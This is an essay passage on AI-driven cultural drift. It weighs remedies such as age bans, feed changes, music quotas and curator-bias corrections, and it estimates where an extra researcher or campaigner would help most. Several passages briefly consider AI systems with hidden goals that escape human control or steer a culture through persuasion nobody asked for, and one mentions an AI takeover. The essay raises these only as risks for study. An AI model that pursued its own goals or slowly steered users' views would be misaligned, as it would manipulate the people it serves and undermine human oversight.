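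Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which took effect in December 2025, provides better data. *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, found that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1% after about three months, while use with or without an account fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Some activity also moved elsewhere. The share of children using Pinterest, which the regulator did not consider restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%.

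Asked why they still had accounts, 50.2% of the children said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% said their account listed a false age, and 18.2% said the platform had guessed their age wrongly. Few used technical tricks or got help from their parents. The problem therefore lay largely with the companies, which had to check ages but stood to lose users by doing it well.

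Users themselves got around Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that developers' productivity recovered fairly quickly. The share of Google searches about VPNs, services that can make a user appear to be in another country, was 20.6 percentage points higher than expected over the first working week. People who rely on a tool for their job evidently have a strong reason to regain access to it.

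But the Australian results also give some reason to think a limit that some children evade can have a lasting effect. The share of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Children who feel less left out have less reason to evade the ban, which could make it easier to maintain. The regulator says it is too early to judge the policy, and opinions that changed over three months could easily change back. If the new opinions last, though, the limit will have changed a norm, which a stopgap isn't supposed to do.

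### When the state takes over the problem

Kulveit and colleagues also worry that even if governments succeed in limiting AI-driven changes in culture, the danger can move from the platforms to the state. Giving voters more control over the state doesn't fully solve this, because a state that responds more to voters is also more exposed to changes in their culture.

The TikTok case supports the first half of this worry. In Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026), law professor Anupam Chander says the law "effectively gave the president the power to select the new owners". The group that took over included Oracle, whose founder Larry Ellison is an ally of President Trump. Users soon accused the app of suppressing videos about immigration raids and Jeffrey Epstein.

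Eight academics checked the accusation using viewing figures for more than 100,000 videos. Views of political videos had collapsed, but so had views of videos about recipes and the Oscars, and the timing matched a data center outage. The researchers found no evidence of systematic political censorship.

That result is reassuring about crude censorship but is little evidence about subtle censorship, which would matter more for cultural drift. One of the researchers, Benjamin Guinaudeau, told the reporter that they would notice if all political content disappeared, but that small changes to the recommendations were nearly impossible to detect without more data from TikTok. So the law did shift power toward the state. Nobody has shown that the state or the new owners misused that power, but outsiders can't rule out misuse. Requiring TikTok to give researchers access would have cost less and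 made the shift safer.

### Communities that learn mainly from one another

Competition between groups might also slow drift without a ban. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* simulates people who use AI either as a complement, taking its advice, or as a substitute, letting it do most of the work.

The simulated people learn a skill such as songwriting. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, and α measures the typical shortfall. Results also vary by an amount β, so a few people surpass the person they copied, and the next generation learns from them. AI reduces both α and β. In one example, using AI as a complement cuts the shortfall by 20% and the variation by 5%, while using it as a substitute cuts both by half.

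In a population of *N* people who all use AI the same way, the skill gained per generation is roughly proportional to

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The average learner differs from the person copied by −α + 0.577β. The table applies both formulas to the simulation's starting values of α = 1, β = 0.5 and *N* = 1,000.

| Use of AI | α | β | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Relative gain per generation |
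|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.500 | −0.71 | 2.74 |
| Complement | 0.80 | 0.475 | −0.53 | 2.76 |
| Substitute | 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.36 | 1.37 |

Substitution, where AI does the task for the learner, helps the average learner most but is by far the worst option for the population as a whole. Someone who lets AI write a song gets closer to the best songwriter's standard than someone who only takes its advice. But progress depends on the rare person who does something better than anyone before, and substitution makes such people rarer. In the simulation, the substituting population led at first, but the complementary population, which only took advice from AI, overtook it after 18 generations.

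People also copy how others use AI, usually from someone more skilled. When everyone can copy anyone, substitution takes over, because people who use AI as a substitute tend to look better at any moment. To see whether groups could prevent this, the researchers divided the 1,000 people into three groups. One began without AI, one with 10% of members using it as a complement, and one with 10% using it as a substitute. When people learned mostly within their own group, the complementary group had time to pull ahead, and its habits spread to the others. The same happened with ten groups.

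The group's boundaries have to be very strong for complementary use to prevail. In one example run, it prevailed when 85% of encounters were within the group, but across 100 runs that varied this percentage, it prevailed only above about 90%. Below that, complementary use sometimes spread for a while before substitution displaced it.

A newsroom could perhaps meet this condition if its reporters picked up nearly all their working habits from colleagues, but a songwriter who learns from strangers' videos could not. One way commercial pressure could undo progress against other drivers is by filling feeds with strangers' work, which weakens the boundaries that protect a group's habits.

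The rescue is also less likely for skills that are hard to copy and leave little room for variation, such as advanced mathematics. With the numbers in the table, substitution would become better for the whole population if the typical shortfall were about six times as large and the variation stayed the same, because accuracy would then matter more than variety.

The paper acknowledges that its underlying model of cultural progress has little direct evidence behind it. The model assumes a single AI system whose effects never change, but developers might make later systems more varied. It also assumes that everyone can tell who is most skilled. That may be reasonable for Go or engineering, but it is doubtful for poetry, where the drift could be a change in which poems people consider good. The simulation supports the claim that individual success can hide a collective loss more strongly than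 the claim that groups will correct the loss.

### Who has to keep paying?

Remedies that someone must keep paying for, with little in return, are most likely to fade. *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) makes a related argument about laws. Using the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance reform, as its case, the paper advises analysts to ask whether a policy will create supporters who defend it after it passes or will undermine its own support.

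A remedy without such supporters can be reversed, as happened at Facebook. Around the start of November 2020, Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its news feed to reduce the spread of untrustworthy election news. University College Dublin reports that these cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. The feed returned to its earlier state in March 2021. No law obliged Facebook to keep the changes, and the users who had benefited from them couldn't easily tell what had been removed.

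The episode also makes the chronological-feed experiment by Guess and colleagues, which ran during the same election, harder to interpret. For part of that period, Facebook's standard feed ranked posts more cautiously than usual, which could have made the algorithm look better than it normally was.

The main remedies for all four drivers can be sorted by the same question about payment. The last column is a prediction, and only a few of these remedies have existed long enough to test it.

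| Remedy | Who keeps paying | Who benefits enough to defend it | Likely to last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More varied answers from chatbots | The developer, with each new model | Few people, since users rarely notice sameness | Only if outsiders repeat their audits |
| Feeds that seek less engagement | The platform, in lost viewing time | Users, but each gains little | Not without a law, unless the loss is tiny |
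| Keeping AI music out of recommendations | The platform, in detection costs | Musicians, and the platform if subscribers prefer it | Yes, while listeners want it |
| Testing models for bad goals | The developer, in delays | The developer, if tests prevent costly accidents | Fairly likely, but weaker in a close race |
| Quotas for local songs | Broadcasters, in lost choice | Local musicians and record companies | Yes |
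| Using AI only as a complement | Each writer or artist, in slower work | The group, but only later | Only in close-knit groups |

Deezer's position is unusually favorable. It now licenses its detection tool to other companies, which recovers some of the cost. Musicians have a reason to support the rule because fraudulent plays could otherwise take a share of their royalties. And 41% of people who stream music say they would like to filter out fully AI-generated tracks, which Deezer plans to let its users do in search by the end of 2026. If listeners came to love AI-generated songs, however, the rule would start to drive them to competitors and might not last long.

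A feed remedy usually hurts one company, which notices every minute of use it loses, while the benefit is spread over millions of people who barely notice it. Quotas, by contrast, greatly benefit a few thousand local musicians, who will complain loudly if a government tries to repeal them. This may help explain why Canada's radio quota has lasted since 1971.

A remedy could deliberately create groups with a reason to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI-generated revenue progressively and using some of the money to subsidize human participation in important sectors. If those sectors included culture, AI companies would pay, and the writers, musicians and editors who received the money would have a strong reason to defend the program. But they would also depend on the government for part of their income, which might make them slower to criticize it.

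## Where would one more researcher or campaigner count most?

Someone who wants to slow cultural drift should probably help get companies to test their AI curators for bias and correct it. Hardly anyone does this, the bias is easy to measure, and few companies profit from the bias. But the ranking depends on how important each driver of drift is, which nobody knows even roughly. Someone who expects AI systems with goals of their own to escape human control has good reason to choose alignment instead, although hundreds of people already work on it.

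### What one more person adds

The standard formula for comparing problems is

good done per extra person = importance × tractability × proportional increase in effort.

The last term is where neglectedness comes in. In a field of *N* people, one more person is an increase of 1/*N*.

Getting a number out of this requires an assumption about how progress depends on effort. The usual one is that each doubling of effort solves the same share *d* of the problem, so going from 10 people to 20 achieves as much as going from 20 to 40. Progress then rises with the logarithm of *N*:

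share solved = constant + *d* × log₂ *N*.

The slope of this curve is *d*/(*N* ln 2). Since 1/ln 2 is about 1.44, one more person solves about 1.44 *d*/*N* of the problem. This is more than *d*/*N*, the average for the *N* newcomers who would double the field, because returns diminish within the doubling and the last newcomer solves only half as much as the first.

The inputs to this comparison are guesses. Suppose the equivalent of 20 people work full time on AI curators, which is more than the published papers suggest but allows for unpublished work inside companies. If doubling their number would solve 10% of the problem, one more person would solve 1.44 × 10%/20, or 0.72 percentage points. For goal-directed influence, suppose that all 600 technical staff in AI safety count and that doubling their number would solve 5%. One more person would then solve 0.012 percentage points. Goal-directed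 influence would have to be 60 times as important as curator bias for one more person to do equal good on either problem.

| Guesses | One more person on AI curators solves | One more person on goal-directed influence solves | Importance ratio needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.72 points | 0.012 points | 60 |
| Doubling the curator field solves only 5% | 0.36 points | 0.012 points | 30 |
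| 50 people already work on curators | 0.29 points | 0.012 points | 24 |
| Only 30 safety researchers do work that would catch slow cultural influence | 0.72 points | 0.24 points | 3 |

The result depends most on the last row, which covers whether general alignment research would stop an AI system from slowly steering a culture. Any plausible correction to the curator figures would change the result less.

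A ratio of 60 also falls within the range that people might defend. Someone who thinks a misaligned system could permanently end human control might call goal-directed influence thousands of times as important as slanted shopping advice, while a person who doubts that AI systems will ever have such goals might put the ratio below one.

### How much can tractability differ?

The 10% and the 5% are guesses, but there may be a limit to how wrong they can be. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, starts with a problem where doubling the effort would solve 10% of it. If the problem were ten times less tractable, solving the same 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort. Few solvable problems are that hard. If it were ten times more tractable, a single doubling would solve all of it, and people rarely leave such easy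 problems unsolved. Most problems worth comparing should therefore fall between *d* = 1% and *d* = 100%.

Tractability could just about reverse the ranking at the extremes of that range. If a doubling solved only 1% of curator bias but all of goal-directed influence, one more person would solve 0.072 points of the first and 0.24 points of the second. Nothing suggests that a doubling would come close to solving alignment.

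The argument depends on logarithmic returns, which are a reasonable assumption mainly when people know little about a problem. If solving a problem could take anywhere from ten people to ten million, each doubling of effort might have about the same chance of being the one that succeeds. Someone who learns more about the problem can make a better estimate. Kwa also excludes problems that may have no solution and problems that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation. Preventing hidden goals in very capable AI systems might be one of these excluded problems, but removing a known direction from a search engine's embeddings clearly isn't.

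### Where the formula misleads

The formula's answer grows without limit as *N* approaches zero, so it can greatly overstate the value of being the first person to study a narrow problem, such as AI judges at Icelandic poetry contests. Anyone can make a favorite project look excellent by defining the problem so narrowly that nobody else works on it.

A campaigner can also easily define the problem more broadly when estimating its importance than when counting the people working on it. They might include everything AI curators touch, such as hiring, shopping, search and feeds, then divide by the few people who publish on AI–AI bias. But specialists in hiring discrimination and search quality also do some of the useful work. Either *N* should include them, or the importance estimate should cover only what those few people can fix.

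A field may be empty because its problem is hopeless, but researchers have already reduced curator bias in the laboratory. Under the first set of guesses, the chance that nobody can correct the bias would have to exceed 98% to cancel a sixtyfold advantage. Adoption is a bigger worry, because a donor who wanted search companies to adopt bias corrections might well find no organization to fund. A commenter on Kwa's post describes assessing adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and rejecting it for that reason.

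Returns can also rise before they fall. Another commenter argues that raising spending on COVID vaccines from $1 million to $2 million would have brought the world no closer to vaccinating billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a great difference. Campaigns may work like this on a small scale. One person who writes to online shops might get no reply, while a group of ten might get a meeting.

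For some work, each additional person contributes about as much as the last. Kwa compares such work to clearing a pile of trash from a backyard. Auditing writing assistants country by country is similar. The fortieth country takes about as much work as the first and matters as much to the people who live there, so the number of existing auditors is no reason to stay away.

A more basic criticism is that the formula is redundant. Anyone who knows how much a doubling would achieve, and how many people already work on the problem, could have estimated directly what one more person would achieve. These critics would use importance and neglectedness only for a first rough ranking, then ask whether opposition, weak incentives or the need for coordination should overturn it.

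To estimate one project's value directly, suppose a researcher spends a year measuring how much accuracy a search company would lose by correcting its embeddings. Suppose also that this work gives a 10% chance that the company adopts the correction, that the correction removes half the bias, and that the company handles 5% of all the choices that AI curators make. The expected gain is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.05, or 0.25 percentage points, about a third of what the formula gave. These numbers are invented too, but someone who has worked at a search company could dispute each of them more easily than "a doubling solves 10%".

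### An earlier scorecard

In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas by how much they might help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Five of the areas appear here, with all scores out of ten.

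| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (turning many people's preferences into group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Preference learning (teaching AI systems what people want) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch gave preference learning a single point because companies would pay for it anyway to sell products. He also thought progress on it would put powerful systems into use sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on rules. For the same reasons, he rated most alignment research as unhelpful for preventing extinction, an unpopular view on the forum where he published it.

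The forecasts have held up fairly well so far. Interpretability, for example, had become one of the largest subjects in AI safety by 2025, according to Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers. The scorecard's main failure, at least as a guide to cultural drift, is that Critch scored only areas where groups were already publishing. It therefore had no row for AI systems' preference for AI-written text, which almost nobody studied before 2023.

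The broad categories also hid neglected work inside crowded fields. Companies spent heavily on preference learning, as Critch expected, but they spent it on getting answers that people would rate highly, and hardly anyone asked how this affected variety. That omission now partly explains shared model bias.

### The four drivers side by side

| Driver | Lever | Metric | Closest precedent | Crowding | Who must act |
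|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model bias | Training data, ratings and default instructions | How often a model's answers match one another, compared with people's | Face-analysis companies cut their error rates after public audits | Many have the skills, few have the job | AI developers |
| Commercial pressure | Ranking weights | What a feed shows, and how long people stay | Facebook stopped counting angry reactions | The most crowded of the four | Platforms, usually under pressure from regulators |
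| AI curators | Corrections to rankings and embeddings | The gap between AI and human choices | Deezer keeps AI music out of recommendations, though it doesn't correct a bias | A few people on measurement, almost nobody on adoption | Search engines, shops and employers |
| Goal-directed influence | Training, audits and release rules | Shifts in opinion that no user requested | OpenAI shelved a model after alignment tests | Hundreds of people or a handful, depending on who counts | AI developers |

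Correcting AI curators' bias toward AI-written text has the weakest precedent, since no company is known to have done it. But it also faces the least opposition. Improving a feed may cost a platform revenue, whereas a search company earns nothing extra by ranking an AI-written page above an equally good human one. The company may still resist a correction that makes its results less accurate, which is a reason to look for one that doesn't.

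Shared model bias ranks a little lower here, mainly because developers must repeat the remedy with every new model and few users ask for it. Its interventions and metrics are at least as good, and many people who could work on it already have the skills.

### Does the driver need a researcher or a campaigner?

Research and advocacy can be neglected to very different degrees, which a single headcount for each driver doesn't show. When almost nobody uses a remedy, persuading people to use it can be worth more than improving it. Suppose a laboratory method removes half of a bias and has a 2% chance of adoption, for an expected reduction of 1%. A researcher who perfects the method raises the expected reduction to 2%. A campaigner who raises the chance of adoption to 6% raises the expected reduction to 3%, even with the imperfect method.

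This example applies to AI curators and, to a lesser extent, shared model bias. Campaigners, lawyers and officials already work on commercial pressure, but they still lack a measure of how feeds affect culture. A researcher who could supply one might add more than another campaigner. Goal-directed influence lacks both researchers and campaigners working on its cultural effects. Someone has to design a test of unrequested persuasion before anyone can campaign for companies to run it.

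Research and advocacy also help each other. Critch argues that a law usually has to look technically feasible before it can pass, so researchers can make a public demand legitimate by showing in advance that companies could meet it. A company can more easily call a demand unreasonable when the solution is ten years away than when the method is already public. By this argument, measuring how much a search correction reduces accuracy would help prepare for a campaign even if no company adopted the correction at first.

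For gradual disempowerment as a whole, 80,000 Hours would put research before policy work. That advice is sensible for a problem this vague, but less convincing for bias in a résumé screener, which an employer could test for next month.

A person's skills may matter as much as any of this. A lawyer who knows the Digital Services Act could easily be ten times as useful on feeds as on embeddings, which is a larger difference than several of the gaps in these calculations. It is smaller than the 60-fold gap, so the ranking is still somewhat useful for people who could do either kind of work.

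### A few feeds with billions of users

People who would put platform law first can point out that curator bias has mostly appeared in experiments, while feeds already influence billions of people every day. The law exists, a few companies control the feeds, and regulators have open cases.

The assumption that each doubling brings equal returns fits poorly here, because a legal case is either won or lost. Suppose instead that one more campaigner raises the chance of a European order to change TikTok's ranking by one percentage point, and that the order would remove 5% of the commercial pressure on the people it covers, who make up a tenth of those affected worldwide. The expected reduction in commercial pressure worldwide is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005 percentage points. That is a fiftieth of the direct estimate for the search project, so commercial pressure would have to be 50 times as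 important as curator bias to justify choosing the campaign over the search project.

But at the right moment, a well-prepared person might raise the chance by ten percentage points, for instance by bringing a lawsuit that no one else would bring. The required ratio then falls to five. Commercial pressure could plausibly be five times as important today, given how much time people spend on feeds. So platform law looks like a poor choice for someone joining a large coalition, but a good one for someone who has found a specific gap, as the Dutch group Bits of Freedom did when it sued Meta.

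Sahoo would go much further than current law. Before releasing a new kind of AI system with a cultural role, such as a companion, a company would need approval and would have to show that the system was culturally safe. Assemblies of citizens chosen by lot would set binding standards for approval. This would prevent harm that regulators now discover years later, but campaigners would need to win a far larger political fight, and no country is known to have tried it.

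### Aligned advisers for everyone

The strongest argument for putting alignment first is that it might solve much of the rest of the problem. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) imagines that everyone has a capable AI adviser that reliably serves their interests. The adviser would warn people when they were losing influence and point out choices they might regret on reflection. Greenblatt thinks this would resolve most of the concern about gradual disempowerment, and that the advisers could later help study the harder question of keeping a whole civilization aligned with its members.

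To get there, Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models, with safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. Many firms could then compete to offer the version that best served its users, much as different web browsers run on the same engine. The proposal might also help with shared model bias, because a newspaper or a language community could train its own version. But versions built on one model could keep many of its tendencies, as the similarity among Meta's models suggests.

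Commenters on Greenblatt's proposal doubt that the advisers would be equal. One expects that if ordinary people have an older model while a government runs tens of thousands of copies of a better one, the weaker adviser will be talked into whatever the government wants. Another thinks that powerful institutions would capture any system for distributing advisers long before the advisers were good enough to protect anyone.

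Culture poses a separate difficulty. Even if an adviser told a songwriter that her taste was changing in a way she might regret, it couldn't give her an audience that still wanted the older kind of song.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes alignment as part of "Phase 1", which people have to get through before they face disempowerment in Phase 2. Even if that order is right, it doesn't settle where the next person should work, because hundreds of people work on the first phase and very few on the second, which may need years of preparation. The next person should work on alignment if each addition noticeably improves the odds of surviving Phase 1. Whether an improvement of 0.012 percentage points per person is enough depends almost entirely on how much is at stake, and for someone worried about extinction, that is far more than culture.

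### An index of human influence

A fourth option is to measure the problem before trying to fix it. One of Kulveit's co-authors argues for this in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), and describes indicators of disempowerment as the project they most wish they could do but are not working on. Even a partial set of indicators would help, partly because any rule that slows disempowerment has to name something officials can check. The co-author thinks a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the listed projects in 10 to 20 hours, and offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans they received. The post later recorded seven, which suggests that some people are interested, but not many.

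Sahoo has proposed a measure called the Cultural Human Influence Index, which has four parts, each scored from 0 to 1. The figures in this table are for an imaginary country.

| Part | What it measures | Figures for the country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | The share of people's attention that goes to human-made work | AI-made work gets 30% of attention in music and 10% in books, with equal weights | 0.80 |
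| Selection | The share of curation decisions under meaningful human oversight, weighted by audience | Feeds reach 9 million people with 10% oversight, and radio reaches 1 million with 100% | 0.19 |
| Participation | The share of social time that people spend with other people instead of AI | 18 of every 20 hours | 0.90 |
| Diversity | The variety of AI-made work divided by the variety of human work, up to a maximum of 1 | 1.5 bits for AI and 2.0 for people | 0.75 |

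The variety score is the Shannon entropy, which is higher when more styles are common. Two bits correspond to four equally common styles. The index is a weighted average of the four parts, and with equal weights this country scores 0.66.

Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies to set the weights, since a small nation with a strong oral tradition may care more about speech than film. Companies with large cultural reach would report their figures every quarter. If any part fell by more than an agreed amount within a year, regulators would have to hold a review, and the companies would have to justify themselves.

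The index has a serious flaw as a measure of drift, because it can rise while a culture becomes more uniform. Suppose people in this country begin to imitate AI, and the variety of their own work falls from 2.0 bits to 1.5. AI output is now as varied as human work, so the diversity score rises to 1 and the index rises to 0.72. Sahoo acknowledges that a shrinking human baseline would require recalibration. A fixed baseline, taken from work made before chatbots were common, would be a better start, though it would penalize a culture for changes its members wanted.

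Companies could also game the selection score. It counts a decision as overseen if a person has the authority to override the algorithm and does so often enough, so a platform could hire staff to make trivial changes. More fundamentally, the index measures how involved people are, and a culture can drift even when people are thoroughly involved in it, as with the Indian writers who wrote their own essays but accepted an AI system's suggestions.

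Starting with measurement is therefore a good choice for someone with a narrower target. A yearly comparison of what AI and human judges choose, or of what people write with and without AI assistance, would be cheaper than a national index and easier to interpret. Delay would also harm this work most, because human writing without AI influence is becoming harder to collect.

### Should anyone make an extra effort?

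A skeptic could accept all of this and still choose another problem. 80,000 Hours lists several reasons to give gradual disempowerment low priority. Capable AI may help people solve it. Disempowerment may do real damage without being an existential catastrophe, or there may be no good remedy. A future in which AI has most of the influence might even be a good one.

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that work on cultural drift can mostly wait. AI may produce most culture, but if people still own most of the wealth, they will decide what sells. Those who let addictive content exploit them will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose better will do well, and others will copy them. Drift is also slow enough that people could respond as it appeared, knowing more than they do now and with better AI to help them, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might leave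 no second chance.

A co-author of the paper replied that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. The co-author gave the example of anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that influence American political discussion on X and even Elon Musk's views. Wealth may not protect anyone from other people's ideas if it doesn't protect the richest person in the world.

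Another participant in the discussion was more hopeful, citing Voltaire. The French court read him despite his hostility to it, perhaps because no equally witty writer took its side. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. Even if supporters of human influence paid for only 1% of the content and their opponents paid for 99%, both sides could be about equally entertaining, and people would be free to pick the one they agreed with. This is a good argument against the fear that the side with more content will win, but it assumes that people see both sides, which depends on the curator.

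Davidson concedes that AI could bring radical cultural change, and he found the case for worrying stronger after trying to make it. He still guesses that the loss of all human power, with alignment solved, is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. That ratio alone wouldn't justify ignoring drift, because in the first calculation the crowded problem had to be 60 times as important to tie. The comparison is loose, since curator bias is a much smaller matter than the loss of all human power, but it shows that a less likely problem can still be the better choice for the next researcher or campaigner.

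*Why do we need social singularity?* disputes the forecast on different grounds, arguing that gradual scenarios include the feedback that increases AI's influence but leave out the feedback that would check it, above all organized resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly to win rules on AI. Many workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organize better than the machine breakers did. Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, so a single worldwide slide looks unlikely.

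The historical point is fair, but these people were resisting visible threats to their work. Boycotts, elections and public consultations all depend on people noticing a loss, as Sahoo points out, and with drift they may not notice one. A screenwriter knows when a studio replaces her, but she may not know that her metaphors have become more like everyone else's.

Even if the public does resist AI-driven drift, that is a weak reason for any one person to stay out of it. The writers' strike needed organizers, and the organizers needed specific demands. Anyone who expects the public to push back should want someone to work out beforehand what it could usefully ask for.
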